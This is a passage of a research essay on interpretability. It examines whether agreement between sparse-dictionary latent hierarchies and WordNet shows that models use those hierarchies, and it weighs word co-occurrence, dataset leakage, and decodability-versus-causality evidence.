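Even if a recovered hierarchy agrees well with WordNet on every score and beats every shuffled control, the model may not use WordNet's hierarchy, in the sense of relying on an owl being a bird when it processes text about owls. A match is evidence that the model uses the hierarchy only if a match would be unlikely in a model that didn't. In practice, a match could easily arise without such use from word statistics, traces of WordNet in the data or labels, the dictionary's design, or information that the model holds but doesn't use.

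### Word statistics

People use the word "owl" near "hawk" more often than near "trout", and near "trout" more often than near "teapot". A model that learned only how often words appear near each other could end up with vectors arranged like WordNet. Nava and Wyart worked out how this could happen.

They counted how often pairs of nouns occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of all pairs that consists of words *i* and *j*, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the two words' overall shares, their measure of co-occurrence is

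$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

The measure is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it lies between −2 and 2. Its average fell steeply with distance in WordNet. The fitted curve for words *d* links apart was $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$, so each extra link cuts the average to about 29% of its previous value.

This table of co-occurrences largely determines the vectors that word2vec learns. Word2vec is older and much simpler than a language model, and it gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear around it. Those vectors follow from the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor, and the leading eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues, account for most of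 the similarities and differences between word vectors.

A case with four animals shows how a tree emerges. Let each animal have a co-occurrence of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its sibling (owl with hawk, trout with shark) and 0.1 with the other two. The table then has these eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Owl | Hawk | Trout | Shark | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
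| Birds against fish | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Owl against hawk | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Trout against shark | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

For example, owl's row of the table gives 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 for the second pattern. If siblings have a co-occurrence of *s* and other pairs have a co-occurrence of *t*, the last three eigenvalues are 1 + *s* − 2*t*, 1 − *s* and 1 − *s*. The split between birds and fish therefore ranks above the splits between species whenever *s* is greater than *t*, which means that animals occur more often with their siblings than with the rest.

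Nava and Wyart proved a general version for balanced trees of any depth. They assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, is always positive and falls as distance grows. The leading eigenvector then has the same sign for every word. Each split also has its own main pattern, and the patterns for higher splits have eigenvalues at least as large as those for lower ones. The eigenvectors thus describe the taxonomy from coarse to fine. WordNet's branches are uneven, so the theorem applies to it only approximately.

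To get word vectors, one scales each pattern to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{owl} &= (0.63,\ 0.55,\ 0.55,\ 0) & \text{hawk} &= (0.63,\ 0.55,\ -0.55,\ 0)\\
\text{trout} &= (0.63,\ -0.55,\ 0,\ 0.55) & \text{shark} &= (0.63,\ -0.55,\ 0,\ -0.55)
\end{aligned}$$

A dictionary with seven latents could reconstruct these vectors exactly and match the seven-entry animal tree perfectly. One latent would point along the first coordinate, which all the animals share. Two would point along the positive and negative sides of the second coordinate, for birds and fish, and four would do the same with the last two coordinates, for the species. On "owl", the animal, bird and owl latents would fire. The vectors contain this tree even though they were computed only from a table of how often words occur together. Training might still not find this solution,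 since a dictionary with one latent per word would be sparser.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Real co-occurrences are much noisier than in this example. To see whether the predicted patterns survive, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 balanced 15-word trees below each suitable WordNet synset. They compared the patterns predicted by the fitted curve with those in two sets of real vectors: word2vec-style vectors calculated from the Wikipedia counts, and the output vectors of Gemma-2B. Their measure of agreement is

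$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^{\top} V_k \rVert_F^2$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the *k* leading eigenvectors of the real and predicted tables. It is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same space, and averages *k*/15 for a random set. Comparing whole sets is necessary because patterns with equal eigenvalues, like the last two in the four-animal case, can mix freely.

Both kinds of vectors beat the vocabulary-wide shuffle described earlier. They also beat a stricter control that shuffles only the 15 vectors within each tree, so related words stay together. The results held with a different decay curve. Using seven-word trees raised the number of usable starting synsets from 21 to 144, and the real vectors still beat the stricter control for most of them.

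Park and colleagues had found that, in Gemma, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. To examine this finding, Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from the fitted curve, without a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' procedure, including the independent samples that guard against set inclusion. The angles were again close to 90 degrees, though more spread out than in Gemma, while randomly chosen parents gave quite different angles. In the example of the four animals, the average of all four vectors is (0.63, 0, 0, 0) and the average of the two birds is (0.63, 0.55, 0, 0), so the difference lies entirely along the second coordinate and is perpendicular to the four-animal average.

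This reproduction still depends on WordNet, which supplied the distances used in the curve. Only the curve's two parameters came from Wikipedia. The reproduction therefore shows that a smooth decline in co-occurrence with WordNet distance would be enough to produce the right angle, but it doesn't show whether the raw counts, with their irregularities, would do the same. The tests on word2vec are better evidence about the raw counts because they used them directly, but they measured the coarse-to-fine patterns and not the angle.

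The co-occurrence explanation is best supported for output vectors, but sparse dictionaries typically decompose activations from the middle of a model. Nava and Wyart also checked the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, using single words such as "Cat" as input. Agreement with the theory was still higher than in both shuffled controls, but much weaker than for the output vectors.

Language models learn to predict the next word from everything before it, whereas word2vec learns from word pairs within a fixed window. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied next-word training in a simplified mathematical model, in which the vector for each context can take any value. They found that training implicitly factorises a table of which words can follow which contexts. In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows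 roots is the tulip", the largest component of this table separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Under further simplifying assumptions, larger components also develop earlier in training. So next-word prediction could well produce the same coarse-to-fine order as word2vec, although a toy dataset with a handful of organisms can't show how closely a full-sized model follows it.

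### WordNet in the data and the labels

A comparison with WordNet is most informative when the model is independent of WordNet, but image models often aren't. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) collected photographs for ImageNet by entering the words of each WordNet synset into image search engines. They sometimes added a word from a parent synset, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". Paid workers then checked each photograph against a definition of the synset. A latent that groups whippets with other dogs is therefore responding to photographs that people selected partly using WordNet.

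The link is less obvious for DINOv2, the model in which Olson and colleagues compared latents with ImageNet's class tree. DINOv2 learned without labels, but its developers at Meta chose its training images largely by their resemblance to ImageNet. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, list the sources:

| Source | Images |
|---|---|
| The full ImageNet collection | 14.2 million |
| Web images similar to the full collection | 56.8 million |
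| Web images similar to the 1,000-class version | 41.0 million |
| Everything else | 30.1 million |

About 79% of the images came from ImageNet or were included because they resembled images in it. The network used to measure that resemblance was also trained on ImageNet photographs.

DINOv2's training included neither class names nor links between classes, so it had no label indicating that whippets and poodles are both dogs. The selection of its training images could pass on only the choice of categories and the number of examples of each. A model trained on photographs clustered around ImageNet's classes may develop a latent for each cluster, and it will learn finer distinctions among dogs if dogs are heavily represented. Such leakage is a good explanation for latents that match single classes, but a weaker one for latents that match the broader groups containing those classes.

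Comparing models with different training data would show how much the selection of images matters. One candidate is Web-DINO, which was introduced in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) and trained on two billion images from a less curated web collection. The paper describes DINOv2's training data as closely aligned with standard vision tests. If the latents of both models matched the ImageNet tree equally well, DINOv2's selection of images would probably not be the reason. But Web-DINO's data may still be curated, so anyone making the comparison would have to check whether WordNet played a part in choosing those images too.

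WordNet's categories can also enter the comparison after the dictionary is trained, through the names given to the latents. Language models learn from text about biology that owls are birds. If one language model labels one latent "owls" and another latent "birds of prey", a second language model can judge whether one is a kind of the other from the names alone. The resulting agreement may reflect what the two language models learned in training more than the structure of the dictionary.

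A simple control would be to give the labelling model random groups of inputs instead of those that activate each latent, and measure how well the resulting hierarchy matches WordNet. Using labelled inputs to match latents to WordNet categories avoids relying on the model's names for them, though ImageNet's labels also come from WordNet.

### Trees by construction

A dictionary designed to form a tree will inevitably match WordNet's shape to some extent. In Tree SAE, for example, a child feature can fire only if its parent does, and Cao proves that the training loss favours parents whose directions line up with their children's concepts. These properties aren't evidence about the model, because training would push the dictionary toward them whatever activations it was given. Hierarchical clustering likewise returns a tree for any data.

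A red ball, a red box, a blue ball and a blue box form a grid, because colour and shape are independent. A method that must return a tree has to split them first by either colour or shape. If the reference taxonomy puts colour first and the method picks an order at random, about half of all training runs will match it perfectly.

The activations could reveal whether the structure is a tree or a grid. Suppose two objects have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if they share only colour or only shape, and 0 if they share neither. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, and colour and shape tie for second place. In the animal tree, a single broad split came second, followed by two narrow ones that each applied to only one branch. A tied pair of patterns that both apply to every object suggests a grid.

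A tree imposed by the architecture can still provide evidence through which features it links. The H-SAE guaranteed that a parent fires whenever one of its children does, but in Grandien and colleagues' image version the children were less specific than their parents. Although the architecture explains why the links exist, any agreement in meaning between those links and WordNet still needs some explanation.

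### Information that the model does not use

Even a dictionary that accurately describes a model's activations may describe something the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes this point about probes. A probe may respond to a correlate of the property of interest, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Later layers may also ignore the property.

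In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchies directly in five domains, including locations and organisms, using four models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from a model's representation of a child, such as Osaka, to its representation of the parent, Japan. Running the map backwards gave each parent a direction in the space of child vectors. They tested the maps on branches excluded from training. For locations, they trained on Europe, Oceania and the Americas and tested on Asia and Africa.

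They measured accuracy, which is how often a child's vector points most strongly along the right parent's direction, and what they call causality. To measure causality, they subtracted the true parent's direction at every layer, added a different parent's direction, and checked whether the model then preferred the new parent as its answer. The table shows the results for organisms. The last column comes from a second set of prompts, which used plain sentences of the form "X is a Y" instead of multiple-choice questions, and from slightly different test items.

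| Model | Accuracy | Causality, multiple-choice prompts | Causality, sentence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

With multiple-choice prompts, the parent was about as easy to read from Qwen3 14B as from Qwen3 8B, but changing it altered the larger model's answer only 12% of the time. Ignorance can't be the reason, because the researchers had kept only items that each model answered correctly. (This filter also makes the accuracy look better than it would on the whole taxonomy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 39 of the 87 entries at one level of the organism tree.)

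Sakata and colleagues found a similar gap when they estimated the directions in one domain and applied them in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the interventions almost never worked.

Sakata and colleagues conclude that, within a domain, the directions are causally relevant, and most of their numbers support this, so the results don't show that the models ignore the hierarchy. The low figure for Qwen3 14B roughly quadrupled when they changed the prompt, so it partly reflects the prompt they used. They also suggest that this model may represent the relevant information in a way that a linear method can't capture. But the results do show that accuracy is a poor guide to causality, since the four models rank quite differently on the two measures.

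The successful interventions showed only a change in which parent the model named when asked for one. A model could store "Osaka, Japan" as a single fact and pass this test without using the hierarchy for anything else, such as inferring that people in Osaka pay in yen.

Similarly, the sparse latents that best reveal a property may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each one. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked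 highly only on their match to the probe and 1% for random ones.

The contrast was smaller when the researchers chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% of answers changing for the shared latents and 8.5% for those that matched only the probe. Truth is also a different kind of concept from "bird". Still, researchers who match latents to WordNet select them, as a probe does, for how well they indicate a concept, and this experiment suggests that many latents selected that way have little effect on the output.

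Information can stop affecting a model's answer partway through the network. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count from the parts of the final layer that represent the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed answers even though probes found little information about the count. A dictionary trained only on the final layer could therefore recover a clear structure that no longer affects the answer.

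### How much a match should change one's mind

These alternatives matter because of how evidence works. The odds that a model uses the hierarchy should rise by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{\text{odds after a match}}{\text{odds before}} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{hierarchy used})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{hierarchy not used})}$$

If a good match with WordNet had a probability of 0.9 when the model uses the hierarchy and 0.7 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3. Finding a good match should then raise someone's probability that the model uses the hierarchy from 50% to 56%. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured either probability, but word statistics alone are reason enough to think that the second is far from zero.

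Shuffled controls compare the hierarchy only with chance, so they can make the same match look decisive. If only one shuffle in a thousand scores as well as the real labels, the corresponding ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900. This ratio does not help rule out a model whose latents follow co-occurrence, because shuffling also destroys the agreement between co-occurrence and WordNet.

Repeating the comparison with ImageNet's tree and ConceptNet doesn't help much, because both share an origin with WordNet. Three independent matches with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would roughly double the odds. But a model that matched one of these taxonomies because of word statistics would probably match the others for the same reason, so the second and third matches would add almost nothing.

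### Structure learned from statistics

The best reply to the co-occurrence explanation is that a model may learn a real hierarchy from statistics, since a language model has little else to learn from. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's toy dataset, words for animals share contexts because animals share properties, such as hunting in groups. A model that picks up this pattern has learned something about animals, and it would be odd to deny that the model has this structure just because we can explain how it learned it.

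This reply is persuasive but limited. It defends two of the four claims that a match might support: that a simple classifier could read the taxonomy off the activations, and that the latents have the taxonomy's arrangement. Both are about what is in the model, whatever its origin. The claim that the training data have the taxonomy's shape needs no defence, because it is already part of the co-occurrence explanation. The reply doesn't establish that the model's computation uses the taxonomy. It also doesn't help when the agreement comes from the labelling model or the dictionary's design, because the structure may then not be in the model at all.

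Nava and Wyart go too far in the other direction when they write that the geometry may be useful to the model but "is not driven by" that use. Their results show that word statistics could produce the geometry even if it didn't help the model. But training might also preserve or strengthen the geometry because it helps with prediction, and their experiments don't test this.

### More informative comparisons

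A better test would measure how much more closely the model's features agree with WordNet than features learned from word co-occurrence alone. Researchers would train the same kind of dictionary, with the same size and sparsity, on word2vec-style vectors calculated from text like the model's training data. They would then match its latents to the same WordNet entries and report the difference in scores. If the language model's dictionary had an ancestor-pair F1 of 0.50 and the word2vec dictionary had 0.48, co-occurrence alone could explain nearly all of the agreement.

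Suppose, again for illustration, that a clear gain over co-occurrence has a probability of 0.6 if the model uses the hierarchy and 0.15 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so someone who was 50% confident that the model uses the hierarchy should become 80% confident after seeing the gain. This only works if the comparison is fair. Word2vec gives each word one vector, whereas a language model's activations depend on the whole context, so the model could gain an advantage just by distinguishing the animal sense of "horse" from the gymnastics apparatus. Averaging each word's activations over many sentences would remove most of this advantage. Vectors calculated from the tables that Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe would be a second, tougher baseline, because they reflect whole contexts and not just nearby words.

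The most useful test items are those where WordNet and co-occurrence disagree. "Tennis" and "racket" often occur together but are far apart in WordNet, while two obscure species of owl may be siblings in WordNet but almost never appear in the same text. A dictionary that groups the owls and separates the tennis terms captures more than simple co-occurrence. An average over all of WordNet would largely hide this, since WordNet and co-occurrence mostly agree.

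Invented words provide a stronger test because they haven't co-occurred with other words in the training data. A text might include the sentence "A dax is a small owl" and mention the dax again a few sentences later. If the bird latent fires on the later mention, it could be responding to the nearby word "owl", so the test needs a control such as "A dax eats small owls", which has almost the same words but a different relation. A bird latent that fired on the later mention in the original text but not in the control would be responding to the definition of "dax".

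To test whether the model uses the hierarchy, researchers would have to combine such examples with interventions and look at effects other than which parent the model names. They might replace the "mammal" direction with the "bird" direction while the model processes text about dolphins. If the model uses the hierarchy, it should become more likely to predict that dolphins lay eggs, but should still predict that they live in the sea. Researchers could also change latents that match "bird" just as well but come from an unrelated part of the dictionary's tree, to see whether a latent's position in the tree matters or only its match with "bird".

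## Why agreement is not necessary, and how hierarchies unlike ours could be found

A model could have a clear hierarchy of concepts and still score badly against WordNet. A low score can also come from an unsuitable reference taxonomy, mistakes in matching latents to its entries, or a faulty sparse dictionary. Researchers have to rule out all three before they conclude that the model organises concepts differently, and they still need direct evidence of how it organises them.

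### Four causes of a low score

Suppose a real dictionary had produced the predator hierarchy used earlier to compare scores. This hierarchy puts hawks and sharks together under "predator" and leaves owls under "bird". It conflicts with the seven-entry animal tree, which sorts animals by descent.

The choice of reference taxonomy is one possible cause of disagreement. To test for this, researchers can compare the same hierarchy with another human scheme. For example, a scheme based on diet might group owls, hawks and sharks, which hunt other vertebrates, and separate trout, which eat mostly insects. The hierarchy contradicted two of the original tree's four leaf triplets and agreed with none. It agrees with the diet scheme on one triplet (hawk and shark together, trout apart) and contradicts none. For each of the other three triplets, only the hierarchy or only the diet scheme specifies a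 grouping. The two contradictions with the original tree therefore came from the choice of reference.

Researchers test the matching by keeping the reference and choosing the latents again with a different method and new examples. The latent first matched to "hawk" might actually respond to hunting scenes, which would be easy to miss if most hawks in the first photographs were hunting. Photographs of perched hawks and hunting owls would reveal the mistake. If the newly chosen hawk latent sits below "bird", the original matching caused the disagreement with the reference.

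The diet scheme doesn't explain why the owl latent isn't below "predator", since owls hunt too. A faulty dictionary could be the cause. If the owl latent has absorbed "predator", a linear probe trained on other predators should still classify owls as predators, even though the predator latent doesn't fire on them. Researchers can also test this without the dictionary by averaging the model's activations for each animal and comparing the averages. If hawks are closer to owls than to sharks, the dictionary probably produced the odd grouping.

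If the grouping passes all these tests, the model may organise animals this way. But nobody can try every reference or every matching method, so passing the tests is weak evidence on its own. Behaviour that the reference taxonomy does not predict would be better evidence. An image model with a predator group should confuse hawks with sharks more often than the animal tree suggests. A language model with such a group, given a new fact about hawks, should extend it to sharks more readily than to pigeons.

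### Swimming pools, billiards and angels

Two groupings that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. The "pool" latent described earlier covers both swimming pools and billiards tables. A latent for birds has angels beneath it as well as several kinds of bird, probably because of the angels' wings and feathers. WordNet puts angels among spiritual beings and separates the two senses of "pool", so a comparison with it would count both groupings as errors.

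If the researchers' explanations are right, both groupings come from the model. It groups the two kinds of pool because their captions share a word, and angels with birds because they look similar. A dictionary trained on DINOv2, which learned without captions, could test this. It should have no latent that covers both kinds of pool, but it might well still group angels with birds.

Another mismatch in the bird hierarchy has more to do with the reference taxonomy. Latents for roosters, hens and eggs sit below "chicken". An egg isn't a kind of chicken, but it is a sensible refinement under Grandien and colleagues' definition, which allows a child to be any more specific aspect of its parent.

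However, a strange grouping may not reflect a real hierarchy. The same researchers describe two common failures in their hierarchies: groups of latents that happen to fire together, and noisy latents with no consistent concept. Both look as strange to a person as a real but unfamiliar hierarchy would.

### What an unfamiliar hierarchy could look like

A language model receives text as words and word pieces, so it might well organise some concepts by spelling. Chanin and colleagues observed one such parent and child in Gemma-2-2B, a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent. Word length can matter too. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the main direction of variation in that model's earliest activations mostly tracked length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern", and this difference in length obscured the relation between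 countries and capitals until the researchers removed such directions.

A model could also group inputs by the text likely to follow them. "The capital of France is" and "She took the train from Lyon to" would belong together, since "Paris" could come next in both. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis of next-word training gives a reason to expect such groups, but none of the studies covered here recovers a whole hierarchy of them. The closest case is a single pair of words, described in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). Researchers taught a model a new word that made it answer in one sentence, and when they asked it for synonyms, it gave "lack". That synonym makes little sense to a person, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions did make the answers much shorter.

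Grouping by data source has better support. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired within the same 256-token stretch. When they divided the latents into two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three clusters, the prose cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for long scientific papers. These clusters form a rough two-level hierarchy based on kinds of document rather than the kinds of thing that WordNet classifies.

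Latents in the same cluster had similar directions, even though they were clustered only by when they fired. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled cluster labels. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the model uses these clusters.

Image models can group things by texture or background rather than by kind. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that represents lizards much like certain plants and fruits, because the photographs have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A hierarchy recovered from this model might place lizards and leaves together under a group for mottled green things.

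A system that acts could group situations by what to do in them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts in Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. One concept combined improving the player's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. Chess players know each of these ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in ways that broke the usual principles, such as giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. The researchers linked this concept to familiar ones, such as control of space, in a graph, but they did not arrange the concepts from general to specific, so it is unknown whether AlphaZero has a hierarchy of plans.

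Finally, a model may have several overlapping schemes and no single tree. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) gives the example of cats, which are related to both dogs and tigers. A tree must place cats with either pets or big cats, but a model can represent both relations and use whichever suits the context.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about categories, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings and general knowledge. Changing the prompt moved each word's vector in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. This suggests that a tree inferred from one kind of prompt need not match a tree inferred from another, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't build any trees.

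### How far human and model concepts diverge

Several studies have compared human and model concepts without a sparse dictionary, so faults in a dictionary can't explain the differences they found. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from classic psychology experiments, including those of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with each item rated for how typical it is. The researchers took word vectors from more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters and sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured the agreement between clusters and categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

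Every model did better than chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for a model's starting vectors and about 0.55 at its best layer. The highest score mentioned, 0.60, came from BERT-large, a much smaller and older model than most of the others. Word2vec did about as well as recent language models at their best, which fits Nava and Wyart's finding that co-occurrence can produce much of WordNet's structure.

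Agreement was much weaker inside the categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so in a model that agreed with them, the vector for "robin" would be closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality.

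Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2$$

where a lower score is better. The first term is the amount of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the average $\bar e_c$ of its category, and β sets the balance between the two. Clusters derived from the models had lower scores than the human categories.

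This result is weak evidence that people compress information less, because human categories would probably score worse whether or not they do. Suppose four animals are divided into pairs, with the hawk paired with either the owl or the shark. The first term is 1 bit either way, so the second term decides which division is better. K-means, the clustering method, chooses its groups to make that second term small. The human categories come from people's judgements, but the term measures their spread with a model's vectors. The findings on category boundaries and typicality don't have this problem.

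### Differences in vision

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared how people and a neural network pick the odd one out of three pictures. They used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. For the network, an older image classifier called VGG-16, they simulated 20 million choices by finding the two pictures with the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one out.

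They then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that could predict each set of choices. Predicting the human choices took 68 dimensions, and predicting the network's took 70. The similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 between people and the network, and the best-matched individual dimensions correlated at about 0.80. Raters who didn't know where a dimension came from judged most human dimensions to be about meaning. The network had far more dimensions based on appearance, or on a mixture of appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP.

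Even dimensions that seemed to match could cover different things. The network's animal dimension was also strong for cages and mesh, and very weak for some pictures of animals. A latent like this might still pass as a match for WordNet's "animal", particularly if the test photographs included no cages.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the same odd-one-out task to find where in a hierarchy image models and people differ. Their triplets tested broad distinctions between very different categories, fine distinctions within one category, or the boundary between categories. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people did. Guessing would give 33%.

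| Type of judgement | Original models | Models retrained on human-like judgements | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were often close to people at category boundaries and furthest from them on broad distinctions, where the weakest model was barely above chance. If latents follow the same pattern, a recovered hierarchy should differ most from a human taxonomy near the top.

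To retrain the models, the researchers first adjusted one to imitate human choices, then had it judge a large number of ImageNet triplets and trained the others on its answers. This moved lizards closer to other animals. It also improved performance in 32 of 40 tests of recognising categories from a single example of each. But people had defined the categories in these tests, which gave a more human-like model an advantage. The tests can't show whether the models' original organisation was better for some other purpose.

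### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The chess study is different because AlphaZero plays better than any person, so a disagreement with human concepts may be a strength. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction that used as few of the network's activations as possible and along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

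Of the resulting concepts, the researchers kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6%. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's own games didn't describe them consistently better than activations from human games.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The table gives their scores and the puzzle counts inferred from the percentages.

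| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the second set of puzzles may have been easier and no comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions. The researchers did include such a comparison when they taught the concepts to a network, and it learned much less from random positions. At least one concept, about valuing space over material, apparently wasn't learned, since a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on it but rejected the right move in a later one.

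### A procedure for finding unfamiliar hierarchies

These studies suggest that models have groupings that people lack, but none recovers an unfamiliar hierarchy. A search for one could combine methods that researchers have so far used separately.

| Step | What researchers have done | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Find subtrees that disagree with the taxonomy but recur across dictionaries | Measured how often single latents recur | Measuring how often links and subtrees recur |
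| Test whether they predict the model's behaviour better than WordNet does | Built trees from a model's confusions, and tested how models generalise new facts | Testing a recovered hierarchy and WordNet as rival predictors |
| Have people label them blind | Had people rate single dimensions blind, and rate pairs of parent and child latents | Mixing unfamiliar subtrees with familiar and random ones |
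| Compare models | Compared the arrangement of concepts across 23 models | Looking for the same unfamiliar subtree in several models |
| Run a positive control | Checked whether dictionaries rediscover known concepts | Planting a known, non-WordNet hierarchy in a small model |

#### Recurrence

An odd subtree that appears in only one dictionary is probably an accident of training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often single latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most latents recurred in either nearly all of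 them or almost none.

Whole subtrees are harder to reproduce than single latents. If four latents recur independently, each with a 75% chance, all four will recur only 32% of the time. For stable latents, with a 95% chance each, all four will recur 81% of the time. The links between them also have to recur. Grandien and colleagues found that the size and depth of their graphs hardly changed between seeds, but two graphs can have the same number of links without sharing any.

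Requiring recurrence would remove some kinds of unfamiliar hierarchy more than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. A hierarchy based on spelling could therefore fail this requirement even if the model has it.

Unstable latents still have some structure. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and this part was much the same in every dictionary. The dictionaries seem to divide the same region in different ways. Researchers could therefore check whether the region spanned by a subtree recurs, even when its individual latents do not. On average, though, requiring stability would lose little that affects the model's output. Removing unstable latents harmed its predictions much less than removing a quarter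 as many stable ones.

A subtree should also recur in dictionaries of different sizes. Requiring this at every size would be too strict, because Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that general latents can disappear at some sizes and return at larger ones. Recurrence at two or more sizes, with several seeds at each, seems a reasonable minimum.

#### Predicting the model's behaviour

Researchers can next test whether the subtree predicts something about the model that they didn't use to find it. An image classifier's mistakes are a natural choice. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* builds a tree from such mistakes alone. It calculates how often the classifier mistakes each class for every other class, combines the two rates for each pair into one measure of similarity, and merges similar classes.

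For the present purpose, the recovered hierarchy and WordNet would compete to predict these mistakes. Let $c_{ij}$ be the rate at which the model confuses classes *i* and *j*, and let $h_{ij}$ and $t_{ij}$ be the depths at which the two classes join in the recovered hierarchy and in WordNet. Researchers could fit

$$c_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,h_{ij} + \gamma\,t_{ij}$$

on some classes and use it to predict confusions among others. The recovered hierarchy does better than WordNet if leaving out *h* harms the predictions more than leaving out *t*. The split has to keep whole classes apart, because all the pairs that include "hawk" depend on the same photographs.

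WordNet can outperform a learned measure of similarity. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) grouped image classes in two ways, by their distance in WordNet and by the similarity of word vectors learned from Wikipedia. Classes grouped by WordNet were harder for a classifier to tell apart than those grouped by word vectors.

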